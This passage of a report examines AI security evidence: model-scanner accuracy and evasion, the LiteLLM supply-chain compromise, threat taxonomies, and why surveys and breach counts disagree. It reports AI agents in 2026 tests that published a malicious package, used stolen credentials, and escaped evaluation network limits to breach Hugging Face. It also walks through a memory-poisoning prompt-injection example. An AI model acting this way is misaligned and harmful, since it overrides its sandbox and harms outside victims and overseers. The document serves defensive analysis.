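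These rates cover only malicious code, because neither MalHug nor ModelShield was designed to find a backdoor in a model's weights. ModelShield would miss a manipulated model that approves a fraudulent invoice, for example, because the model makes no unusual request to the operating system. The number of models with manipulated weights could be much lower or higher.

### How accurate the scanners are

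Most scanners are static, meaning they read a model file without running it. They usually compare the functions it calls with a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case tested four static scanners on their 41 malicious models. They also used the older collection of 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones on which Kellas and colleagues had tested PickleBall.

| Tool | Found among ModelShield's 41 | Found among the older 84 | Harmless files wrongly flagged or blocked, out of 252 |
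|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleBall | Not tested | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 (0%) |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is meaningless because the 41 models are the ones it found. The comparison also leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed but another scanner would have caught.

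The static scanners also did poorly in the first column because many of its 41 models seem to have been made to evade them. Twenty-four have "bypass" in their names, and several names include the scanner the model is meant to fool. ModelScan's 29% therefore reflects its performance against adaptive attackers more than its performance on ordinary malware. It did much better on the older files.

Fickling's results show how much a score can depend on file format. Fickling couldn't read the type of archive that many of the older files used, and it flagged every harmless file in that collection.

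ModelShield missed 37 of the older files, partly because of problems with the collection itself. Twenty-three of those files ran without doing anything malicious, including 16 that only printed text. Another contained no malicious code and was in the malicious group by mistake. Some of the rest needed Windows or a missing package, and others contained errors that stopped them from working. After the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five more files.

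Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models to estimate how many malicious ones ModelShield had missed in the large scan. Together, the scanners flagged 565, and a manual review confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had found five of the eight. If those 10,000 models were typical, the true rate would be at least one in 1,250, about twice the main estimate, but eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

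The other 557 flags were false alarms, about 70 for each malicious model. Staff who see warnings like these will soon learn to ignore them.

PickleBall's errors have a more direct effect, because the 20% of harmless files it rejected would not load at all. Developers who need one of those models may turn the protection off.

Before uploading a file, attackers can also test it against the public scanners and change it until none of them flags it. Ali and Case tried 29 published methods of evading scanners. No static scanner detected all of them, but ModelShield, which runs the model, did. A scanner that runs models can still miss malicious code that waits for a certain time or input before it acts. The researchers recommend using both kinds of scanner.

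For most companies, the choice of file format probably matters more than the choice of scanner. All 41 malicious models used formats that can carry code, and none used safetensors.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, described earlier, began with the compromise of the security scanner Trivy. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured automated process in Trivy's code repository. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy in other projects' build systems.

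Developers who requested an established version of the component could therefore receive the attackers' code. According to Akamai, this appears to have given the group access to the passwords and keys of every organisation that ran the component while the malicious code was in place. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign then moved through npm, the internal code repositories of Aqua Security (Trivy's developer) and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI.

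The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that both versions were gone from the registry by 16:00. On 27 March, the campaign reached Telnyx, a package for building telephone services.

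InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a figure of more than 40,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release. This is plausible for such a short period. The package normally had about 3 million downloads a day, which works out at:

3,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes

The compromised release would then account for about half the usual number, and many of the remaining users may have pinned an older version.

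A download does not necessarily mean an infection. PyPI reports that the malware ran during installation, so a program that only copied or scanned the package would not have triggered it. Repeated downloads by automated systems also inflate the count. But a single download could infect many machines if a company included the package in a shared software image. The number of affected organisations could therefore be far below 40,000, but the download count alone can't show how far.

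The clearest victims are the suppliers, because the attackers gained the ability to publish malware under their names. Datadog Security Labs advises users to treat every machine or automated build that installed a malicious version as if all its credentials had been exposed. That is sensible advice for responding to an attack, but counting every such machine as a confirmed theft would be a mistake.

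### The worms of May and June 2026

Two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, hit software developers a few months later. SC Media describes them in a summary of a report by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open group that publishes security guidance.

The Mini Shai-Hulud malware compromised more than 170 packages "representing over 518 million downloads". The download figure appears to measure the packages' popularity, and most of those downloads may have been of clean versions. SC Media reports much less confirmed harm. OpenAI said that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material, and the company replaced certificates in response.

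The loss was small, but it makes OpenAI a confirmed victim and shows that a leading AI developer can be compromised through ordinary software packages.

Miasma put backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages for cloud services (in the software, not in a model's weights) and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. Disabling a repository interrupts the work of people who depend on it, but doesn't show that any of them installed malware.

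Both waves affected more than AI software. They are connected with AI partly because the malware used configuration files for coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Changes to such files can make malicious code run again in later sessions, so a developer who removed the infected package but didn't check the assistant's settings could remain exposed.

### Malicious agent tools are harder to count

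To estimate what share of agent tools are malicious, researchers would need to take a representative sample of MCP servers or skills and check what each one does. Ox Security's 22% figure, mentioned earlier, isn't such an estimate, because it covers only servers the company had already marked as suspicious. If the company had marked 1% of all servers, for example, the confirmed cases would make up 0.22% of the total.

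Malicious tools are also hard to count because someone else may run them. The owner of a remote MCP server can change its behaviour after a scanner has tested it, whereas a scanner can download a model and keep a copy.

### When AI agents carried out the attack

In two incidents in 2026, an AI developer was testing its own agents when they attacked outside systems. Both incidents had real victims, but no criminal was involved.

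SC Media reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. It created a malicious package and published it on the public PyPI registry. This resembles slopsquatting, except that the missing name came from the instructions and the attacker was an AI agent.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose scanner installed the package and exposed credentials that the agent used to enter the company's infrastructure. PyPI removed the package.

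The 15 systems are better evidence than the 40,000 LiteLLM downloads because the malicious code is known to have run on all 15. As with Trivy, the attacker got in through a security scanner. Companies that scan packages by installing them should do so on machines without credentials an attacker could use.

In a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5 (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The test used only simulated systems, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

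The other incident took place at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the network restrictions of an evaluation, partly by exploiting OpenAI's internal store of software packages. They then used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. According to SC Media, the agents ran code on 41 machines that process datasets, gained access to private repositories and credentials, and reached other connected systems.

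A breach of a registry could do more damage than the malicious uploads that scanners look for. An intruder able to change stored files could replace a popular model under its real name, and everyone who downloaded the latest version would get the altered copy.

SC Media doesn't report that the agents altered any hosted model, or that a check ruled this out. A company that recorded the hash of a Hugging Face model before July can check that model by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes.

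## Why do expert reviews classify these threats differently?

Expert reviews classify these threats differently because their readers make different decisions. A developer wants a list of weaknesses to check before releasing a product, while an investigator wants to record each step an attacker took. The same attack can be one entry in one scheme and several in another, so the number of attacks can't be inferred from the number of entries.

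### What each scheme is for

The table includes three schemes mentioned earlier: the International AI Safety Report, the NIST taxonomy and the Japanese catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two "top ten" lists, one for applications built on LLMs and one for agents.

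| Scheme | Main readers | What one entry describes | Basis for choosing entries | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Policymakers | A risk from general-purpose AI | Writers' judgement, after outside review | Research and incident reports, with gaps stated |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Researchers and compliance teams | An attack, by stage and by the attacker's goal and access | Survey of research | A published attack |
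| MITRE ATLAS | Defenders and investigators | A technique for one step of an attack | Observed attacks and realistic tests | A demonstration or an incident |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, August 2026 | Developers and security teams | A risk in an application | Community vote, adjusted with incident data | Expert judgement and incident records |
| OWASP list for agents, December 2025 | The same, for systems that act | A risk in an agent | Practitioners' contributions | Expert judgement |
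| Japanese catalogue, April 2026 | People choosing countermeasures | An attack, by the part of the system it targets | Papers, mostly from security conferences | A published attack |

Bengio and colleagues limit the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and make no policy recommendations. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers then decide what to change.

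They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Attacks on AI systems get a single box, Box 2.1, which is short because its chapter is mostly about attacks made with AI. Its length doesn't show that they consider these attacks minor. They warn that the attacks are particularly serious when an AI system does sensitive work, such as helping with an organisation's cyber defences. They also mention hostile inputs and interference with development under malfunctions, so these attacks appear in two of their three categories.

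AISI Japan lists attacks and their impacts separately. Prompt injection can cause nine of the 15 impacts it lists, including leaked data, corrupted data and unwanted refusals, while knowledge poisoning is linked to only one, a malfunctioning model. These are counts of the kinds of harm that researchers have reported, regardless of how often each has occurred.

The two OWASP lists overlap. An email assistant that can send replies is an LLM application and also an agent, so its developers need both lists.

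### Where each scheme puts the same attack

The next table adds the academic review of 78 papers on prompt injection by Wang and colleagues, whose tests of defences came up earlier.

| Scheme | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Retrieval poisoning | Backdoor | Supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Named in Box 2.1 | Mentioned in Box 2.1 without a definition | "Database poisoning" | A result of tampering | Named in Box 2.1 |
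| NIST | Control of queries, or of material the system reads | Control of training data | Control of material the system reads | Control of training data or the model | Depends on what the supplier provides |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique | A technique | A technique | Part of manipulating a model | A technique |
| OWASP, LLM applications | First entry | "Data and model poisoning" | "Vector and embedding weaknesses", among others | "Data and model poisoning" | "Supply chain" |
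| OWASP, agents | Hijacked behaviour | No separate entry | Memory poisoning | No separate entry | An entry on agents' supply chains |
| Japanese catalogue | An attack on inputs | An attack on training | "Knowledge poisoning", an attack on inputs | Data or model poisoning | No attack type, only a capability of the attacker |
| Academic review | Its whole subject | "Supply-chain prompt injection" | "Supply-chain prompt injection" | The same, if planted through training data | The source of some injections |

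Wang and colleagues use "prompt injection" unusually broadly, to include payloads in training data and retrieved documents. The 250 poisoned documents that implanted a backdoor in an earlier experiment could therefore count as a prompt injection, though AISI Japan would call the same experiment data poisoning. Both would be describing the experiment correctly, but their totals for prompt injection cover different sets of attacks.

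The OWASP list for LLM applications mixes several kinds of entry. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and the supply chain is a route into the system. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are consequences. "Excessive agency", giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, is a design fault. Vector and embedding weaknesses belong to one component, the search system that finds documents for the model. An incident normally has a method, a route and a consequence, so several entries can correctly describe it.

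Backdoors show how these categories overlap. Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained*, a guide to the 2025 edition, puts malicious weights under "supply chain" and backdoors planted through training data under "data and model poisoning". The invoice model described earlier belongs in both categories because a contractor poisoned it before the publisher signed it.

In Box 2.1, Bengio and colleagues define supply-chain compromise as manipulating AI components before deployment. This overlaps with tampering, since a supplier who poisons a dataset does both. They define database poisoning as corrupting the information that an AI system relies on, which could mean either training data or reference documents.

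### One event in every scheme

Suppose a company's coding agent reads a web page while looking for help with an error. The page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to remember that a package called "fastparse-pro" has replaced the usual one. The agent saves this in its memory. Two weeks later, a developer asks the agent to add a feature. It retrieves the note and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.

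The event, package name and coding below are invented. The coding counts every entry whose definition fits some part of the event, except impacts that a scheme lists separately.

| Scheme | Entries | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2 | Prompt injection and database poisoning |
| NIST | 1 | Control of material the system reads |
| MITRE ATLAS | At least 3 | Prompt injection, memory poisoning and supply-chain compromise |
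| OWASP, LLM applications | 3 to 5 | Prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain, with two possible additions |
| OWASP, agents | At least 3 | Hijacked behaviour, memory poisoning and misuse of a tool |
| Japanese catalogue | 2 | Prompt injection and knowledge poisoning |
| Academic review | 1 | Indirect prompt injection |

One attack on one company therefore produces at least 15 entries across the seven schemes.

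Some of these counts depend on judgement. Box 2.1 has no obvious place for the package, because the agent was already in service when it installed the package. AISI Japan's "code injection" attack type covers code embedded in an AI model, not an ordinary software package like this one. Under its scheme, the attacker's control of the machine would count as "system compromise", an impact of the prompt injection.

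Reviews disagree most about how to classify attacks on an agent's memory. ATLAS has a separate technique for them, numbered AML.T0080 according to the news digest AI Security Platform. But in OWASP's LLM list, prompt injection covers both the planted page and a line written into long-term memory, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. The saved note could also fall under the misinformation entry, since the agent acted on a false claim as fact. If the agent searches its memory the way other systems search documents, vector and embedding weaknesses would be the fifth entry to apply.

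The count would also change if the page had made the false claim without telling agents to remember it. Under the definition used so far, that wouldn't be a prompt injection, because the text contains no instruction. OWASP's definition would still cover it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says OWASP defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, which doesn't require an attacker.

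A more detailed scheme would produce even more entries. The security company CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 named techniques, while AISI Japan treats prompt injection as one of 12 attack types. The page in the example could use several of CrowdStrike's techniques at once, such as hiding the text and imitating an official notice.

To make the schemes easier to use together, OWASP's 2026 list maps its entries to NIST, ATLAS and OWASP's own list for agents (OWASP, 2026). This helps a company find the same attack under another name, but it doesn't make the counts comparable, because one entry often matches several in another scheme. Labels can also make it unclear who was attacked. Claw Times reports that OWASP mapped eight incidents from early 2026 to both of its lists. One was an attack carried out with AI, in which attackers used Claude to help them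 break into Mexican government agencies.

### What an OWASP rank measures

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list, as it did in the previous edition, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

OWASP tested its community's vote against incident data for the first time. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records and could classify 6,639 of them. Any ranking that combines a vote with incident data depends on how much weight each gets.

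An example with invented weights and scores shows how much this matters. Suppose the vote counts for 75% of the total and the incident data for 25%. Out of 100, prompt injection scores 100 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, while misinformation scores 20 and 95:

prompt injection: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5

misinformation: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 95 ≈ 38.8

With equal weights, the scores would be 55 and 57.5, and misinformation would rank higher even though the threats themselves had not changed. On the real list, misinformation finished seventh. The security company Invicti reports that it had the widest gap between the two measures: it ranked near the bottom among practitioners and near the top in the incident record.

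OWASP credits defenders for the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. Both explanations are guesses, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims never found out, or if the databases were poorly suited to recording this kind of flaw. If OWASP is right, poorly defended companies should have many more incidents than well-defended ones that face similar attacks.

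A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another. The first could be slightly worse than the second or ten times worse. And a risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less serious. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain fourth and data and model poisoning fifth in the new ranking. Each dropped one place because excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Supply chain fell in the same year that attackers compromised LiteLLM and dozens of other packages.

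Excessive agency's new position is better supported. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. His company sells protection against it, but agreement between two kinds of evidence is still more reassuring than a vote alone, although it doesn't tell a company how likely an incident is.

### What a count of papers measures

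Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar by hand until 20 October 2025. They used two search phrases for attacks and three for defences, and left out papers on jailbreaking and on agent safety in general. This gave them 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences. Because they used more phrases for defences, the higher count doesn't show that defence gets more attention. They could also have missed papers that describe a similar attack as "memory poisoning" and never use the term "prompt injection".

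The number of papers on a subject mostly reflects what researchers find interesting and can test. Six of the 37 attack papers describe attempts to tamper with a score, such as the verdict of an AI system that reviews academic papers. Only four describe attempts to leak data, although EchoLeak and several other flaws demonstrated in commercial products allowed data leaks. Academics have an obvious interest in attacks on peer review and can test them without access to a company's mailboxes.

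The attacks studied in the literature also differ from those found on the web. Thirty of the 37 papers concern integrity and two concern availability. In the search of web pages described earlier, the most common apparent purpose was to disrupt an AI system or spoil its output. The categories don't match exactly, because a spoiled summary is an integrity problem, but crude disruption is clearly more common on the web than in the research.

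A common attack may produce few papers because researchers have nothing new to say about it. For example, attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, but researchers have understood that type of flaw for decades. A rare attack with an interesting mechanism, however, can occupy several research groups for years.

Paper counts are much better for showing gaps in research, and Wang and colleagues use them that way. All 41 defences in their review protect integrity and 17 also protect confidentiality, but none protects availability. They also found that researchers still mostly test defences against handwritten attacks rather than automated ones.

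### Why a checklist need not estimate frequency

Security teams use OWASP's LLM list as a checklist when they look for threats and test systems, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A checklist is useful if it reminds developers of fixable problems they might have missed. OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. This advice is sensible for an assistant with access to payments, whether one email in a thousand or one in a million carries an injection. The ranking is less useful than the entries, because a developer whose application loads models from unknown sources should start with supply-chain risks, whatever their rank.

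The other schemes are also defensible for their own purposes. ATLAS would divide the coding agent's mistake into several steps, at any of which the company could have stopped the attack, for example by requiring approval before the agent installed a package. NIST's focus on access helps a company rule out some attacks. If the company never trains or fine-tunes a model, an attacker can poison training data only through its suppliers. A company can use AISI Japan's catalogue to work back from the harm it fears most to the attacks that could cause it. A hospital worried about leaks of patients' records from training data would find that several types of attack can cause them, including data poisoning.

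Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers, who they say face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. These readers need to know how strong the evidence is, and a ranked list would do little to show them.

An insurer would have the most trouble using these schemes. To price coverage for the coding agent, it would need to know how many companies run such agents, how many of those companies lost money in a year, and how much they lost.

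## Why do polls, breach studies and incident counts disagree?

Polls, breach studies and incident counts disagree because they measure different things in different groups. Polls record what people worry about, and breach studies record what selected victims report. Telemetry, the data that security companies' products collect automatically, records what those products can detect. Incident databases record what becomes public. None of these sources shows how often attackers succeed against companies that use AI.

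### Four sources compared

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a poll of executives and other specialists. IBM (2026) sponsors the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a yearly study of breached organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public reports of harm involving AI.

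| | World Economic Forum | IBM | Verizon | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 804 people in 92 countries | 602 breached organisations | Over 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 breaches | Events that somebody has reported publicly |
| Dates | Poll ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 | No fixed period |
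| Question | Has each risk increased, decreased or stayed the same? | Interviews about a breach, including whether it targeted AI | None, because analysts classify existing records | None, because editors review reports |
| What counts as AI-related | "AI vulnerabilities", which the printed question doesn't define | An attack on AI models or applications | None of the seven main types of action is specific to AI | Harm or near harm in which an AI system may have played a part |
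| Denominator | People who answered | Breached organisations | Usually breaches | None |
| Sponsor | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture | IBM, with research by the Ponemon Institute | Verizon | A non-profit group |

The three studies with fixed dates all end before March 2026, so they don't cover the compromise of LiteLLM that month or the breach of Hugging Face in July.

### The Forum's 87%

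The best-known figure comes from a World Economic Forum survey, which asked whether each of seven cyber risks had increased over the past year. Of the 804 respondents, 87% said yes for AI vulnerabilities. Fraud and phishing came second with 77%.

The World Economic Forum's 87% figure is the share of respondents who see the risk from AI-related vulnerabilities growing. It doesn't show how many organisations attackers have hit, or even how much the risk has grown. A risk that everyone thought had risen slightly would score 100%, while one that half the respondents thought had doubled could score 50%. Yet the Forum writes in its report that 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the "fastest-growing cyber risk", although it didn't ask them which risk was growing fastest.

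Later accounts of the survey result moved further from the question. The press release, the World Economic Forum's *New Report* (2026), states that 87% of respondents "experienced rising AI-related vulnerabilities". Deccan Herald (2026) reports that about 87% of organisations in the Asia-Pacific region had experienced such vulnerabilities. That may be a separate regional result, but it also presents an opinion as an experience. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) includes prompt injection among the vulnerabilities, although the printed question doesn't mention it.

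The answers also depend on who responds. The World Economic Forum asked 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives which risks worried them most. The chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second, but the security officers didn't put them in their top three. Chief executives of highly resilient organisations ranked AI vulnerabilities first, and those of insufficiently resilient ones ranked them fourth. Concern may therefore reflect how closely an organisation follows security rather than how exposed it is.

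Concern about AI also extends beyond attacks on AI systems. Only 15% of the chief executives chose the technical security of AI systems as their main worry about generative AI. Twice as many chose data leaks, and 28% chose attackers' growing capabilities.

### One thousand firms, five percentages

The same events can produce a high rate of concern, a low rate of breaches and a high share of victims without a particular safeguard. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and one year produces these invented results:

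| What someone might report | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that think AI risks are growing | 870 of 1,000 | 87% |
| Firms that had any breach | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Firms that had a breach targeting AI | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Breached firms whose breach targeted AI | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Firms with an AI breach that lacked access controls on their AI | 9 of 10 | 90% |

All five percentages are correct, but a reader who mistook the 20% for a share of all firms would expect 200 AI breaches instead of 10.

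The 90% can't show whether access controls work, either. If 900 of the 1,000 firms lacked them, the breach rate would be 1% both with and without controls (1 in 100 and 9 in 900). If only 500 lacked them, the rates would be 0.2% with controls and 1.8% without, a ninefold difference. A study of breached firms only can't distinguish these cases, because it has no data on how many of the firms that weren't breached had controls.

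### What IBM's victims reported

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) says that 21% of the 602 breached organisations in IBM's latest study, or about 126, reported a security incident involving an AI model or application. IBM (2025) had reported 13% a year earlier. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, calls the 21% a share of "all breaches", which a reader could easily take to mean breaches everywhere.

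IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. It also says that only 40% of all the organisations studied used such controls. Together, these figures allow a rough comparison inside the sample:

| | Organisations | Lacked AI access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Breach targeted AI | 126 | 116 (92%) |
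| Other breach | 476 | 245 (51%) |
| All | 602 | 361 (60%) |

The gap between 92% and 51% is better evidence for access controls than the 92% alone. But the two figures may come from different questions, and an organisation that has just had an AI breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate. The comparison also leaves out organisations that avoided a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* claimed that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached", but it studied breached organisations, so it can't establish this for organisations in general.

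Many of the AI-related breaches didn't involve manipulating a model. The two most common causes IBM lists, at 27% each, are badly configured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces. This fits the vulnerability records described earlier, in which ordinary software flaws dominate.

IBM also gives an average loss of $5.89 million for incidents involving prompt injection. If no cause exceeded 27%, that average comes from at most about 34 organisations. They don't count as confirmed victims because they are anonymous and outsiders can't check whether an injection caused the loss, so the figure is compatible with the lack of confirmed victims among the public cases described earlier. It is still a good reason to suspect that some real cases are missing from the public ones.

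The sampling and cost estimates limit what anyone can infer from these results. ComplexDiscovery explains that Ponemon chose organisations by judgement instead of at random, and thinks the selection favours those with more mature security programmes. Ponemon didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed, and it estimated costs instead of taking them from financial records. Each year's study also uses different organisations, so part of the rise from 13% to 21% could come from the change of sample.

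Even within this study, "AI-related" can refer to three different results. Attackers targeted AI in 21% of the breached organisations. One in four organisations that suffered a malicious attack said the attackers had used AI, most often for deepfakes and impersonation. And 43% had a security incident involving shadow AI, meaning unapproved AI tools. These groups can overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

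### When two surveys show opposite trends

The World Economic Forum found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that in IBM's study, the share with strict approval processes for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%, and the share with regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

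Both trends could be real. A company can assess a tool without having a strict approval process. IBM also studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its sample may leave out companies that avoided one by improving their security.

The choice of category can also reverse a trend. IBM's headline figure for organisations without an AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68%, but it combines organisations that have no policy with those still writing one. The first group shrank from 41% to 35%, while the second grew from 22% to 33%. The same data therefore show that fewer organisations have a finished policy and that fewer have yet to start one, and a report could lead with either.

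### Verizon's 31%

Verizon reports that attackers first got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches. The figure covers flaws in any software, whether or not the attacker used AI or the victim had an AI system. It is a share of the roughly 20,000 breaches left after analysts excluded those caused by employees' errors or misuse.

In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon says these breaches started with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". Some readers took this to mean that the breaches involved AI. Reuters described all of them as AI-related in its headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, made a similar mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and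 Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full title attributes 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

Verizon wrongly said in its release that employees' use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%. In the full report, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not".

The rules for classifying breaches also affect the results. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with stolen or abused credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Three percentage points of that drop came from adding a new category, pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to persuade someone to help. Credential abuse is still the most common method, at 39%, if analysts count every step of a breach instead of only the first.

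The growing number of breaches in the report is also a poor measure of whether the danger has increased. Verizon says it gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. These changes would raise the total even if attackers had been no more active. They could also raise ransomware's share, which went from 44% to 48%.

These records may include attacks on AI systems without labelling them as AI attacks. Verizon defines an incident as an event that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data. If instructions hidden in an email made a company's AI assistant delete stock records, that would be an incident, and if they made it send out the customer list, that would be a breach. An analyst could record either attack under an older category such as hacking.

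### Telemetry and the claim of 16 minutes

Telemetry can produce very large samples. Verizon's data include 858,440 events in which data-leak prevention software detected material going to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type of material. Shadow AI's share of the non-malicious insider actions detected by such software quadrupled in a year.

These events are policy violations, and most of them probably involve no attacker. One employee can cause hundreds of them. The software records only what it can detect on the devices where customers have installed it, so a new detection rule could increase the count without any change in employees' behaviour. A company that doesn't buy such software contributes no events, however much data its staff paste into chatbots.

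Security companies also publish results from their own tests. According to one claim, tested AI systems were compromised in a median of 16 minutes. People have attributed this figure to both the security company Zscaler and the International AI Safety Report, though the attribution to the report is unverified. Even if the report quotes the figure, it would not be a second independent source, because it reviews other people's research.

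Even if the median of 16 minutes is correct, its meaning depends on which systems it includes. Suppose testers attack 100 systems and break into 30 of them. The median could be 16 minutes for those 30, even though the testers failed to break into the other 70. The meaning also depends on what counted as compromise, since extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions is much less serious than stealing a company's files. And the time a hired tester needs to break in doesn't show how often criminals try.

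### What reaches a public database

The AI Incident Database covers much more than attacks on AI systems. A self-driving car crash and a voice-cloning scam can both qualify, so its total can't serve as a count of prompt injections or poisoned models.

An attack on an AI system appears in a database only if the victim notices it, recognises that AI was involved and lets the public find out. Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks, victims notice 20%, they identify the AI system's role in half of those, and 10% of the remaining cases become public:

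1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 10

If a new law raised the disclosure rate from 10% to 30%, the database would gain 30 entries instead of 10, even though attacks had not increased. These figures are invented, but the effect applies to any count that depends on disclosure.

Double counting has the opposite effect. A database can merge several news articles about one event, but its editors have to decide what counts as one event. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's roundup of incidents, as summarised by SC Media, lists the Mini Shai-Hulud malware as one wave of attacks. Someone else could count each of the more than 170 compromised packages, or every company that installed one. The roundup covers incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026, but the malware spread in May and June, so a database organised by date of attack would put it in the second quarter. Anyone who combined the two sources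 could count it twice.

Large datasets with many contributors can also count the same breach more than once, because a forensic firm, an insurer and the police may all report it. Verizon says it cannot match individual cases to what it knows from elsewhere because its data is anonymous. That anonymity may also make duplicates harder to find.

### What large companies disclose

Companies' own publications are another possible source. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included the 100 largest and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers used a language model to look for statements that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications.

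Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The estimate is higher because the other 900 companies acknowledged risks less often. The interval is meaningful because this study, unlike IBM's, used random selection.

Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others), fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Security weaknesses in AI systems themselves were not among the top five.

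This doesn't contradict the Forum's 87%. An executive may tell a pollster that AI vulnerabilities are growing but see no reason to put that in an annual report, where investors and lawyers will read it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without doing much about it. They counted any statement that recognised a risk, even if the company described no response. Their result measures public acknowledgement, so it can't show how many companies have suffered an attack or are unprepared for one.

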